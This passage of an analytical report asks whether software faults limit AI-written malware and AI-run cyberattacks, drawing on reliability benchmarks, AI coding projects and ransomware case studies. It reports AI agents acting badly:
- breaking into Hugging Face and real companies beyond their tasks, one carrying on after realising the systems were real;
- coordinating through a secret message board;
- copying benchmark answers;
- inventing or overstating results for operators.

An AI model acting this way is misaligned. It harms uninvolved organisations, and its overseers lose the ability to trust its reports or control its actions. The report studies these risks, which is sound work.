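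NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. This was probably deliberate. *What Is NotPetya?*, an explainer from the security vendor 1Kosmos, says that the malware's creators built it mainly to destroy data and that it did not keep the information needed for decryption. A vendor's explainer is weak evidence of motive, but the attribution to a military intelligence agency also suggests intent, since such an agency has little use for ransom payments.

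NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine is harder to explain. If the attackers wanted to hurt only Ukraine, the damage in other countries was the result of a very expensive bug. If they did not care who else suffered, it was an outcome they had accepted. The White House called the attack "reckless", which fits indifference better than a mistake, but public evidence does not settle the matter. NotPetya is therefore poor evidence that bugs make attacks worse, and if anything, most of the cost of this attack, the costliest on record, came from software that worked.

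### Office computers and physical plant

Errors seem to have mattered more in the attacks on industrial equipment than in the attacks on ordinary computers, where much of the harm had already happened by the time the error had an effect.

| Attack | What worked despite the error | What the error spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Infecting some 200,000 computers | Further spread, and the permanent loss of some files |
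| KmsdBot | Infecting computers, and later infecting them again | About two days of attacks |
| Morris worm | Reaching thousands of computers | Staying unnoticed |
| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | A blackout of about an hour | The attempt to disable four relays |
| Triton | Getting into the safety system | Staying hidden, and perhaps an attempt to cause damage |

One reason is the number of targets. WannaCry could fail on every Windows XP machine and still infect plenty of others, but a refinery has only one safety system of the kind the intruders needed. Another is that a plant's safety devices tend to shut it down safely when an intruder makes a mistake. Office computers have few such defences, and their owners are usually harmed by the shutdown itself.

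The grid malware, however, caused a blackout despite its many faults. Software for attacking a physical plant must be correct for the particular equipment there, but it evidently does not need to be well made in general. Money spent on identifying that equipment may help an attacker more than money spent on cleaner code.

Greenberg counts only three pieces of malware aimed at physical destruction: Stuxnet, the Ukrainian grid malware and Triton. Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges, and the other two destroyed nothing. Three attempts are too few to estimate how often such attacks fail.

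### What is missing from the record

Among the five attacks with a fairly clear error, the error reduced the harm in four and increased it in one. Even if these attacks were a random sample, the true share of errors that reduce harm could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because all five are famous, several of them because of the error.

The public is least likely to hear about attacks that fail completely. Suppose 100 attacks contain a serious bug, and 80 of them fail completely, 16 do part of the intended harm, and four do more harm than intended. If the public hears about a tenth of the first group, half of the second and all of the third, it will know of 20 attacks, four of which the bug made worse. Serious bugs will then appear to make 20% of these attacks worse, when the true share is 4%. This bias makes premise 3 look weaker than it is.

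A second bias works in the other direction. Analysts look for bugs when an attack goes strangely or when victims hope to get their files back, but they have little reason to look for bugs that changed nothing. Analysts found some of the misreadings in the grid malware only years after the blackout, using a purpose-built laboratory. If another 100 attacks contained bugs that changed nothing, only 80 of 200 faulty attacks, or 40%, would have failed, and it would be wrong to say that faults "usually" make an attack fail.

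Successful attacks can stay hidden too, especially when the attackers are still waiting to use their access. Sergio Caltagirone, then Dragos's director of threat intelligence, told Greenberg that "it's what we're not seeing that's the most dangerous thing".

The errors also came from human programmers, and some were very simple. Testing the code once against any relay would have revealed the reversed addresses, and a few more lines of code would have kept a missing space from crashing KmsdBot. Wolfram expects AI systems to catch human slips like these, so an attacker who had an AI system check the code might well have avoided both. Morris's choice of one in seven would have been harder to catch. He had thought about the danger and taken a precaution, and the code implemented it correctly. A reviewer would have had to know how thousands of other people's computers would behave once the worm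 was spreading among them.

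## How reliable AI-written software is now

Human programmers made all the errors in those attacks, but premise 2 of the sceptical case is that AI systems now write complex software with serious faults. Ordinary software is the best place to test this, because companies and researchers publish much more about it than about malware. These tests probably make AI systems look more reliable than they would be at writing malware, since attackers get fewer chances to test and correct their software.

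### Time horizons at 50%, 80% and 99%

METR measures time horizons on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve puts the agent's chance of success at those levels. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

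The table shows METR's figures for two of Anthropic's models, followed by two attempts to extend them to 99%.

| Model | 50% | 80% | 99%, extending METR's curve | 99%, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | about 7 seconds | about 4 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | 4 minutes or less | 14 minutes or more |

Opus 4.5 completed half of the tasks that were nearly five hours long, but it completed 80% only when the tasks were under half an hour. Mythos Preview reached the same 80% success rate on tasks about seven times as long, and METR published the two results less than five months apart. Part of the increase may come from the change in tasks, because METR tested Mythos Preview on a newer and larger set.

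The 99% columns are calculations from METR's figures, and METR does not publish them. Its curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, (*t*/*h*)^β equals 1/4, so the two published horizons for Opus 4.5 give a β of about 0.58. At 99% success, (*t*/*h*)^β equals 1/99, so the 99% horizon is about 7 seconds. The last column uses Ord's constant failure rate instead, which gives a 99% horizon more than 30 times longer.

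If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon is 32 hours rather than 16, and its 80% horizon stays the same, METR's curve becomes flatter and the 99% horizon drops from 4 minutes to 50 seconds. The model would then look less reliable on easy tasks because it did better on hard ones, so none of the 99% figures are credible.

METR gives several reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. A few broken tasks would also distort the result, since even a perfect agent would score only 98% if one task in fifty had a faulty test. Six attempts per task also provide little information about rare failures, because an agent that succeeds in all six could have a true success rate as low as 61%. METR does expect the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the other two, so the missing figure doesn't imply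 that high reliability has stopped improving.

The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. On the other hand, companies have released stronger models since METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026.

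### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs other programs written in JavaScript, and it gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its original language, Zig, leaves the programmer to manage memory by hand, and memory errors caused many of its crashes. In May 2026 its creator had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he did it in 11 days:

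1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the result up as a guide.
2. He tried the method on three files.
3. Agents translated all 1,448 files. For each one, two other agents looked for mistakes and a further agent applied the corrections.
4. Agents fixed about 16,000 errors reported by the Rust compiler.
5. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and repaired the program until every test passed on six platforms.

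Up to 64 agents worked at once, and the project cost around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He was the only engineer supervising, and for most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, some agents deleted one another's work. Others were told to make the code compile and replaced the functions that would not compile with empty ones.

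Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. That is one for every 28,000 lines of the original, and his team has fixed them all. The count dates from eight weeks after he merged the code, so it leaves out any that users found later. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

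Two of the regressions show what kind of bug can survive more than a million automatic checks. In one, the agents had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the version of a program that users receive, so the bug appeared only in the users' version. In the other, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects had.

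Even so, the result seems to work well. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code, its programming tool, since June 2026, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a software developer, found the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code in July, though Bun had not yet made a full release of that version.

### A compiler with an answer key

Anthropic's C compiler, the 100,000-line program that de Moura criticised, was written with less supervision. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents worked on it without internet access and without anyone actively directing them. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

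Carlini worked hard on it, mostly on the tests. He collected existing test suites and wrote new tests when he noticed new kinds of mistake. He thinks the tests have to be nearly perfect, since "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the core of Linux, because all 16 kept running into the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, a well-established compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random, while Claude's compiler handled the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to be in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug.

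The finished compiler has many known defects. It cannot build every project, and its output runs more slowly than GCC's with all optimisations turned off. One piece of start-up code for ordinary PCs was over 60 kilobytes when Linux allows 32, so GCC has to compile that piece instead. More worryingly for large programs, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to get past these limits but did not fully succeed. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, was generally impressed. According to Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, he compared it to "a competent textbook implementation".

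Carlini used Claude Opus 4.6 and believed he had nearly reached its limits. Three months later, Sumner's agents translated a program five times as long as Carlini's. They ran on a newer model, and their task was easier in one respect, because the old program already specified everything the new one should do.

### How much the tests contributed

The port of Bun also provides a rare example of AI-written code before anyone has tested it. After agents had translated every file and other agents had reviewed every line, Sumner writes, "Absolutely none of it worked yet." This was partly because he had forbidden the agents to compile the code while writing it, in order to save time.

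A more informative number comes from the agents' first full test run on Bun's test servers, where 972 of about 4,200 test files failed even though the agents had already spent some time repairing failures on a single machine. Two days later, only 23 failed. So the agents repaired faults very quickly once a test had shown them where to look, but before that, code that several agents had already read was failing roughly a quarter of the test files.

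People had built those tests over years, and Carlini's agents could use GCC, which other people had developed over decades. An attacker can find similar help for standard parts such as compression, but no reference program exists for taking over a particular company's network.

### A company that doubled its output

Large showcase projects may be unusual, so it helps to look at a whole company that writes its software with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers there propose changes to a program through pull requests, which their colleagues can accept or reject. The average active developer made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

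If the extra changes had been full of serious faults, the company should have rejected or later undone more of them. The share of changes it accepted fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call "essentially flat". That is a little generous, since the share it did not accept rose from 9% to 15%. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

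Acceptance is weak evidence of quality here because people were reviewing changes less closely. The share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The same thing may be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which covers 224 organisations with AI projects, reports that humans reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. However, the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor.

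In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human review still generally decreases as the signs of automation increase.

Undone changes are better evidence because they usually follow a real failure, but somebody has to notice the failure, and it has to be bad enough to undo the whole change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all changes grew 1.8 times, but He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

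### Agents that finish with help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents have become more successful at the tasks that the company's researchers give them. But in the previous six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

This means agents finished fewer than 50% of such tasks alone, whatever their success rate. If they succeeded at 80% of them, for example, they completed fewer than 40% without help.

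Agents might have exceeded this ceiling if people had left them alone, because some interventions were probably unnecessary. The outcomes are also uncertain because an AI classifier judged them. Still, OpenAI concludes that agents need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks, and an AI system acting on its own would have to work without that steering.

### Insecure code

In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that almost half of the short programs it obtained from five AI models contained bugs, many of them serious enough for an attacker to exploit. CSET had chosen requests that were likely to produce such bugs. This is one of the best-known findings about AI-written code, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

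A different kind of figure, from 2026, comes from Bun. After the port, Sumner's team set up a system that feeds automatically varied input to the parts of Bun that read files. 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes. Some of the bugs may have come from the original Zig code. The figure also covers only one program, which agents had already reviewed and tested at length, so comparing it with CSET's "almost half" does not show a trend.

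Neither figure is strong evidence of whether an attack would work. A program can do its job perfectly and still be insecure, and a vulnerability in a wiper matters to its author only if defenders find and exploit it in time.

### Scores that are too low and too high

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, should measure reliability more clearly than company records do. SWE-bench Verified was the main programming benchmark for a long time. It has 500 problems from real open-source projects. An agent receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests then check whether it succeeded.

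OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 of the benchmark's problems that one of its models often failed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair with a different name failed. Others checked for repairs to bugs that the description left out. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved only the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

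Scores can also overstate how well AI models repair unfamiliar code, because the models learn from the same public code that the problems come from and may remember the answers. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and official solution of one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

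OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. A contributor to the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of it unsolvable.

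If 30% of the problems are broken, an agent that solves all the others scores 70%. To reach 80%, it must also pass about a third of the broken ones. It might do that by guessing what the tests require or by remembering the official solution. It might also pass with an incomplete fix, since OpenAI's engineers found tests that check too little in 9.4% of the benchmark.

Some agents looked up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor, which makes programming tools, blocked access to those records and restricted internet access. This account is second-hand,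 and Cursor has a competing model, but a fall of that size would fit the other findings.

Agents have plainly improved since 2024, even allowing for these errors. But the errors matter a great deal for premise 2, because the success of a long attack depends on whether each step is 95% or 99% reliable, and a benchmark with this many broken problems can't be used to distinguish those two rates.

### Long work without tests or help

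None of this evidence measures how often an AI system succeeds at long tasks without tests or human help. METR's tasks come closest because nobody helps the agents, but the agents get clear instructions and can run their code as they work. Mythos Preview would therefore probably succeed less than 80% of the time on three-hour tasks if it could not test its work.

A catastrophic attack might need software that would take a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours, to write. If an AI system has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person 16 hours, METR's curve gives it a 12% chance on a 160-hour task, while assuming a constant failure rate per hour of task length gives 0.1%. No measurement yet shows which estimate is closer.

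The port of Bun succeeded even though it would have taken a human far more than 160 hours. METR's definition of a task helps explain why. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could divide them up. Much of the port consisted of separate problems like these, with 1,448 files to translate and thousands of errors to fix, and the tests caught most of the mistakes before they could affect other parts of the work.

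Premise 2 is therefore only partly true. AI systems still write code with serious faults, but they can find and repair most of these faults within days when good tests exist. The premise is strongest for software whose important behaviour nobody can test in advance. In that case, it rests mostly on the lack of good measurements and on how badly Bun performed before tests had been used to find and fix its faults.

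## Errors in AI-written malware and in attacks run by AI

For years there was too little AI-written malware to judge how reliable it was. One of the first known cases was FunkSec, a ransomware group that appeared in late 2024. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) reports that the group seemed to develop its malware with AI help and named over 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month. However, many of the files it leaked came from older campaigns, so the number of victims is doubtful and is weak evidence of whether the software worked.

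Better evidence came in 2026, from criminals' software and from AI agents that broke into real companies. It more directly tests premise 2, that AI systems write such software with serious faults, and premise 3, that the faults usually make an attack fail.

### Ransomware that nobody can undo

VECT is ransomware that its developers have offered to other criminals since December 2025. To restore an encrypted file, the criminals need a secret key and a nonce, a random number that the program uses only once.

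Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) reports that the program handles files of up to 128 kilobytes correctly. In a larger file, it encrypts four pieces of up to 32 kilobytes each, using a new nonce for each piece. But each nonce overwrites the previous one in memory, and the program saves only the last, so nobody, including the criminals, can restore the other three pieces.

Check Point Research calls the result a wiper and writes that the first three quarters of every large file are unrecoverable. Its own breakdown of a damaged file is less drastic, because VECT leaves everything outside the four pieces unencrypted. The permanent loss is therefore never more than 96 kilobytes per file:

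| Size of file | Lost for good | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 200 KB | 96 KB | 48% |
| 1 MB | 96 KB | 9% |
| 10 MB | 96 KB | 0.9% |
| 10 GB | 96 KB | 0.0009% |

These pieces can matter more than their size suggests because they include the beginning of the file, where many formats keep the information a program needs to open it. A specialist might still recover most of a large database, but a short report or a photograph may well be lost.

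A second bug limited the damage. The version of VECT for servers that host many virtual computers offers three modes, and the default is supposed to encrypt 100% of each file, but the program ignores the choice and always encrypts the same small pieces. Hackread's *Paying Ransom Won’t Help as VECT 2.0 Ransomware Destroys Data Irreversibly* reports that Halcyon, another security company, found a different bug with a similar effect, a memory error that makes the "Full" mode skip most data. VECT also starts so many parallel tasks that they slow one another down, which gives defenders a little more time.

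VECT's developers could have found the nonce bug by encrypting one photograph and trying to restore it, yet every public version has the bug. Victims may not discover it until after they have paid, because the ransom note offers to restore up to four small files as proof, and VECT can restore only small files.

Criminals also began advertising the Sicarii ransomware in December 2025. Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift* reports Halcyon's finding that the program creates a new pair of keys each time it runs, encrypts files with that pair and then discards the private key needed to decrypt them. Halcyon treats this as a coding error, but some doubt remains about the gang's motives. The gang presents itself as Israeli, which Check Point suspects may be a pose. If its real purpose is to destroy data, discarding the key would be deliberate.

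If both faults are genuine, they increase the harm only for firms that have no backups and would have paid the ransom. Firms with good backups can still restore their files, and those without backups that refuse to pay would have lost theirs anyway. If 25 victims in 100 would have had to pay and were willing to, the faults cause those 25 to lose their files permanently instead. The faults may also prevent some later attacks, since criminals earn nothing once victims know that paying is useless. Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon has already advised victims, "Don't pay a Sicarii ransom."

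Encryption errors can also help the victim, as some of WannaCry's did. IBM's *From Thanos to Prometheus* describes ransomware that encrypted files so poorly that IBM's team could build a tool to restore customers' files without the criminals' key. IBM adds that such mistakes are rare and that most organised gangs encrypt properly. A fault tends to help the victim if it exposes the key and to hurt the victim if it destroys the key.

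### Did AI write the faulty ransomware?

The evidence that AI wrote VECT is thin. Its Linux versions do not run on computers that appear to be in certain former Soviet countries, including Ukraine. Most ransomware groups removed Ukraine from their lists of excluded countries after Russia's invasion in 2022. Check Point Research suggests that either an AI model wrote VECT's list from older training material or the developers reused old code. Tom's Hardware's *Ransomware accidentally destroys all files larger than 128KB preventing decryption* is more confident than Check Point's own wording. It reports that Check Point thinks the code was "likely vibe coded using AI", meaning that someone let an AI system write it with little checking.

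Halcyon has "moderate confidence" that Sicarii's developers may have used AI tools, which could have contributed to the error. They may not have used AI at all, and if they did, it may not have caused this mistake. Human programmers can also overwrite a number or discard the wrong key.

VECT and Sicarii are therefore poor evidence for premise 2, but they are better evidence against premise 3, which concerns the effects of faults regardless of who made them.

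### A working implant in a week

The evidence of AI authorship is much stronger for VoidLink, malware for Linux servers. Its main part is an implant, a program that stays on a computer after a break-in and runs the attacker's commands. Check Point Research at first thought VoidLink was the work of a large and experienced team (*VoidLink*, 2026).

VoidLink's developer left a folder open on a server. It contained instructions to TRAE, a programming tool with a built-in AI agent, and a detailed plan for three teams and up to 30 weeks of work. The plan looked AI-written, and VoidLink's code closely followed the plan's rules. Check Point gave the plan to TRAE and got similar code. It concludes that AI wrote almost all of VoidLink, probably under one person's direction.

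The earliest planning document is dated 27 November 2025. A test report from 4 December describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines, an average of over 12,000 lines a day. A report from the project's own files would be weak evidence by itself, because AI models sometimes report success too early. But by then someone had submitted a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware, so the code at least existed and compiled.

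Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* examines source code for VoidLink's rootkit, the part that hides the attacker's programs from a computer's owner. Elastic, a security software company, obtained the code and found at least four generations of the rootkit and many failed attempts. One component, which hides network connections from a single monitoring command, went through ten versions. The early ones were unreliable, and Elastic concludes that another method made the kernel, the core of the operating system, unstable. Elastic calls the final solution "elegant".

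These failures support premise 2 for AI's first drafts. They are weaker evidence about the finished program, because the developer could test each draft on a real Linux system and ask the model for another. Servers all over the world run the same versions of Linux, and anyone can install a copy, so a developer can test whether malware stays hidden on a Linux server far more realistically than whether it would damage a particular refinery.

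The finished rootkit still had weaknesses. For example, the attacker's orders arrive disguised as ordinary pings, short messages used to check whether a computer is switched on. VoidLink never replies to them, so a monitoring system can notice the missing replies. Elastic based its assessment mainly on the leaked code, which doesn't show how often the program failed on victims' machines.

Check Point Research thinks VoidLink shows what AI can do for "capable developers", but Elastic Security Labs believes somebody with moderate knowledge of Linux could now produce such a rootkit with an AI model's help. If Elastic is right, many more people could write one. Either way, the developer had to know what to ask for and recognise when a version had failed.

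VoidLink is also not destructive software. It persists on a machine and stays under its author's direction, which are two of the four things such software generally has to do. Neither company reports that it damaged anything. But it does weaken the view that AI systems can't write large, complicated malware. Check Point learned how VoidLink was made only because of the open folder, so there may be other programs like it that nobody has identified as AI-written.

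### An agent that reported false successes

An attacker can also let an AI agent carry out the break-in. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude in September 2025 to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, or roughly 15% of the targets if a handful means four or five.

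People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Other researchers questioned how independent Claude had been, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

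Claude's most troublesome errors were in its reports, where it frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

When real successes are rare, even a low rate of false reports can make most of an agent's reported successes wrong. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 possible weaknesses, of which ten are real. It recognises all ten but wrongly reports 2% of the other 990, which adds about 20 false reports. About two thirds of its reported successes are then wrong, even though it judged 98% of the cases correctly.

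An attacker can check a stolen password in seconds by trying it. Checking an AI's claim that a program will destroy a company's backups is much harder, because a realistic trial might reveal the attack. False reports from the AI are therefore a bigger problem for a destructive attack than for a theft in which the attacker can inspect the stolen files.

Faulty malware was hardly a problem for GTG-1002, because the group used little new malware. It relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, which Claude operated through a framework the group had built. An attacker who can use existing tools that work does not need AI systems to write reliable new ones. This weakens the argument that bugs limit AI-run attacks, for every stage of an attack that such tools cover.

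Anthropic reported no destruction from the campaign. The group was after information, and Anthropic banned its accounts during an investigation that lasted about ten days. Claude's errors slowed the operators, who still got into several organisations.

### Thirty-two steps without a defender

Claude's performance in September 2025 is a poor guide to later models. By the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version had completed it in six of ten.

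If all 32 steps had to succeed and were equally hard, these results would imply a success rate of 96.3% per step for the first version and 98.4% for the second. Unrepaired failures would have fallen from about one step in 27 to one in 63.

The improvement is uncertain because, with so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Nobody was defending the network, so an agent could continue after noisy mistakes that would have ended a real attack.

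### Intruders that were trying to pass a test

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several AI models' hacking skills, the models broke into Hugging Face without anyone having asked them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

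The agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published before it knew whose agents they were. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials, but it found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on other services.

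Many other organisations use the public files, so an intruder who altered them unnoticed might harm far more than one company, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers at once. It is unclear whether these agents could have done that.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. If every action had to succeed, the agents would have needed a failure rate of about one in 25,000 just to have an even chance. They were almost certainly less reliable than that. Many of the actions were presumably separate attempts to find a way in, and a failed attempt just led to the next one. Multiplying the success rates of single actions would have made this attack look impossible.

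Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents also coordinated through a secret message board. Sharing discoveries probably made their errors less of a setback, since one agent's success could help others that were stuck.

The AI systems that attacked Hugging Face do not seem to have been trying to cause damage. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a benchmark called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The attack ended after Hugging Face's security team cut off the agent's network access. The company then changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

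### A mistaken belief that made the damage possible

Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access at three organisations. Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access. Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It used simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities.

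The three incidents involved different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In four runs it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of company data. It realised each time that the systems were real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in PyPI, a public library of code for the programming language Python. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.
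- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Mythos 5's error resembles the gardener's mistake about her thermometer. Its reasoning would have been sensible if the network had been a simulation. Early in the run, it noted that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the network was fake, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026. When other machines began to install the software, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

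This error made the attack more harmful. If Mythos 5 had believed the evidence that the internet was real, it might have stopped, though Opus 4.7's behaviour shows that it might not have. The software also harmed a security company that was unrelated to Claude's task and that Claude did not know existed. A system can therefore harm bystanders without making any progress towards its goal. Premise 3 omits this possibility because it equates a failed attack with a safe outcome.

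Mythos 5 also kept trying when it ran into smaller problems. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. It could not find a free number, and it tried several times to get money for one but failed. Eventually it found an email provider that did not require a number. A finished program with no alternative built in would have stopped at any of these failures, but they only delayed the agent.

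Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of its models. Anthropic also wrote the account itself, and in July it was still arranging an independent review by METR.

### What kept the damage small

None of these cases came close to the catastrophic threshold, and the sources report no deaths. Even if every victim lost $870 million, as the drug maker Merck did to NotPetya, an attack would need about 230 victims to cause $200 billion of damage. VECT's website listed two victims in April 2026, although such lists usually leave out victims who have paid the ransom.

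| Case | Known damage | What mainly limited it |
|---|---|---|
| VECT | Two listed victims, with some data lost for good | Few successful break-ins |
| Sicarii | Files that nobody can decrypt, number of victims unclear | Probably few successful break-ins |
| VoidLink | None reported | Purpose: hiding and control |
| GTG-1002 | Intrusions at a handful of organisations | Purpose: espionage; then Anthropic's bans |
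| OpenAI's agents | Internal data and credentials exposed, machines rebuilt | Purpose: passing a test; then Hugging Face's defenders |
| Anthropic's tests | Three organisations breached, malicious software run on 15 systems | Purpose: passing a test; in one case the model stopped |

Bugs were not the main limit on the harm in any of these cases. The errors in VECT and Sicarii made some losses permanent, and Mythos 5's false belief led it to attack real systems. AI errors clearly hindered the attacker only in GTG-1002, where people corrected for them. These cases support Premise 3 less than the older attacks do, in which four of the five clear errors reduced the harm. But this sample is no more representative, since ransomware that crashes before encrypting anything may never reach the news.

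Access seems to have been the main limit on the ransomware, but an attacker can have access and still do little. VECT's developers had a partner, TeamPCP, that had planted malware in several software packages used by many organisations. They also offered VECT to every registered member of a large criminal forum. Despite this reach, their website listed only two victims, both from TeamPCP's attacks. Perhaps few criminals wanted to use VECT, or perhaps its faults put them off. If its faults put them off, then bugs did limit the harm, by making the software unattractive.

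The agents' intent did the most to limit the damage from their attacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had credentials and several days inside the network. Someone who wanted to destroy data could probably have done much more harm with the same access, but only to one company. To cause catastrophic damage, the agents would have had to destroy data at hundreds of large companies, or tamper with something that all of them use, before defenders reacted. None of the agents tried to do this, so these cases don't show whether AI errors would defeat such an attempt.

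Defenders caught only some of these attacks. Hugging Face detected its intruders and shut them out, and PyPI's security system removed Mythos 5's software after about an hour. But Claude breached three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

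## How far machine-checked proof and safer languages reach

AI systems can repair most of the faults in their code within days when good tests exist. An attacker who cannot run realistic tests needs another way to remove faults. Premise 4 of the sceptical case is that formal verification will not provide one soon. The proofs Parnas had seen by 1985 covered neat mathematical programs of well under 500 lines. Researchers have since proved whole operating-system kernels correct, and AI systems have begun to write the proofs.

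### What proof cost before AI

The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, which took 20 person-years, has about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof for every line of code. Its developers estimate that they could cut the work to 8 person-years, according to the undated essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

The same essay puts the proof of CompCert, a compiler for a large part of the C language, at 6 person-years. The proof shows that the machine code it produces does what the C program prescribes, so any bug in the C program carries over into the machine code.

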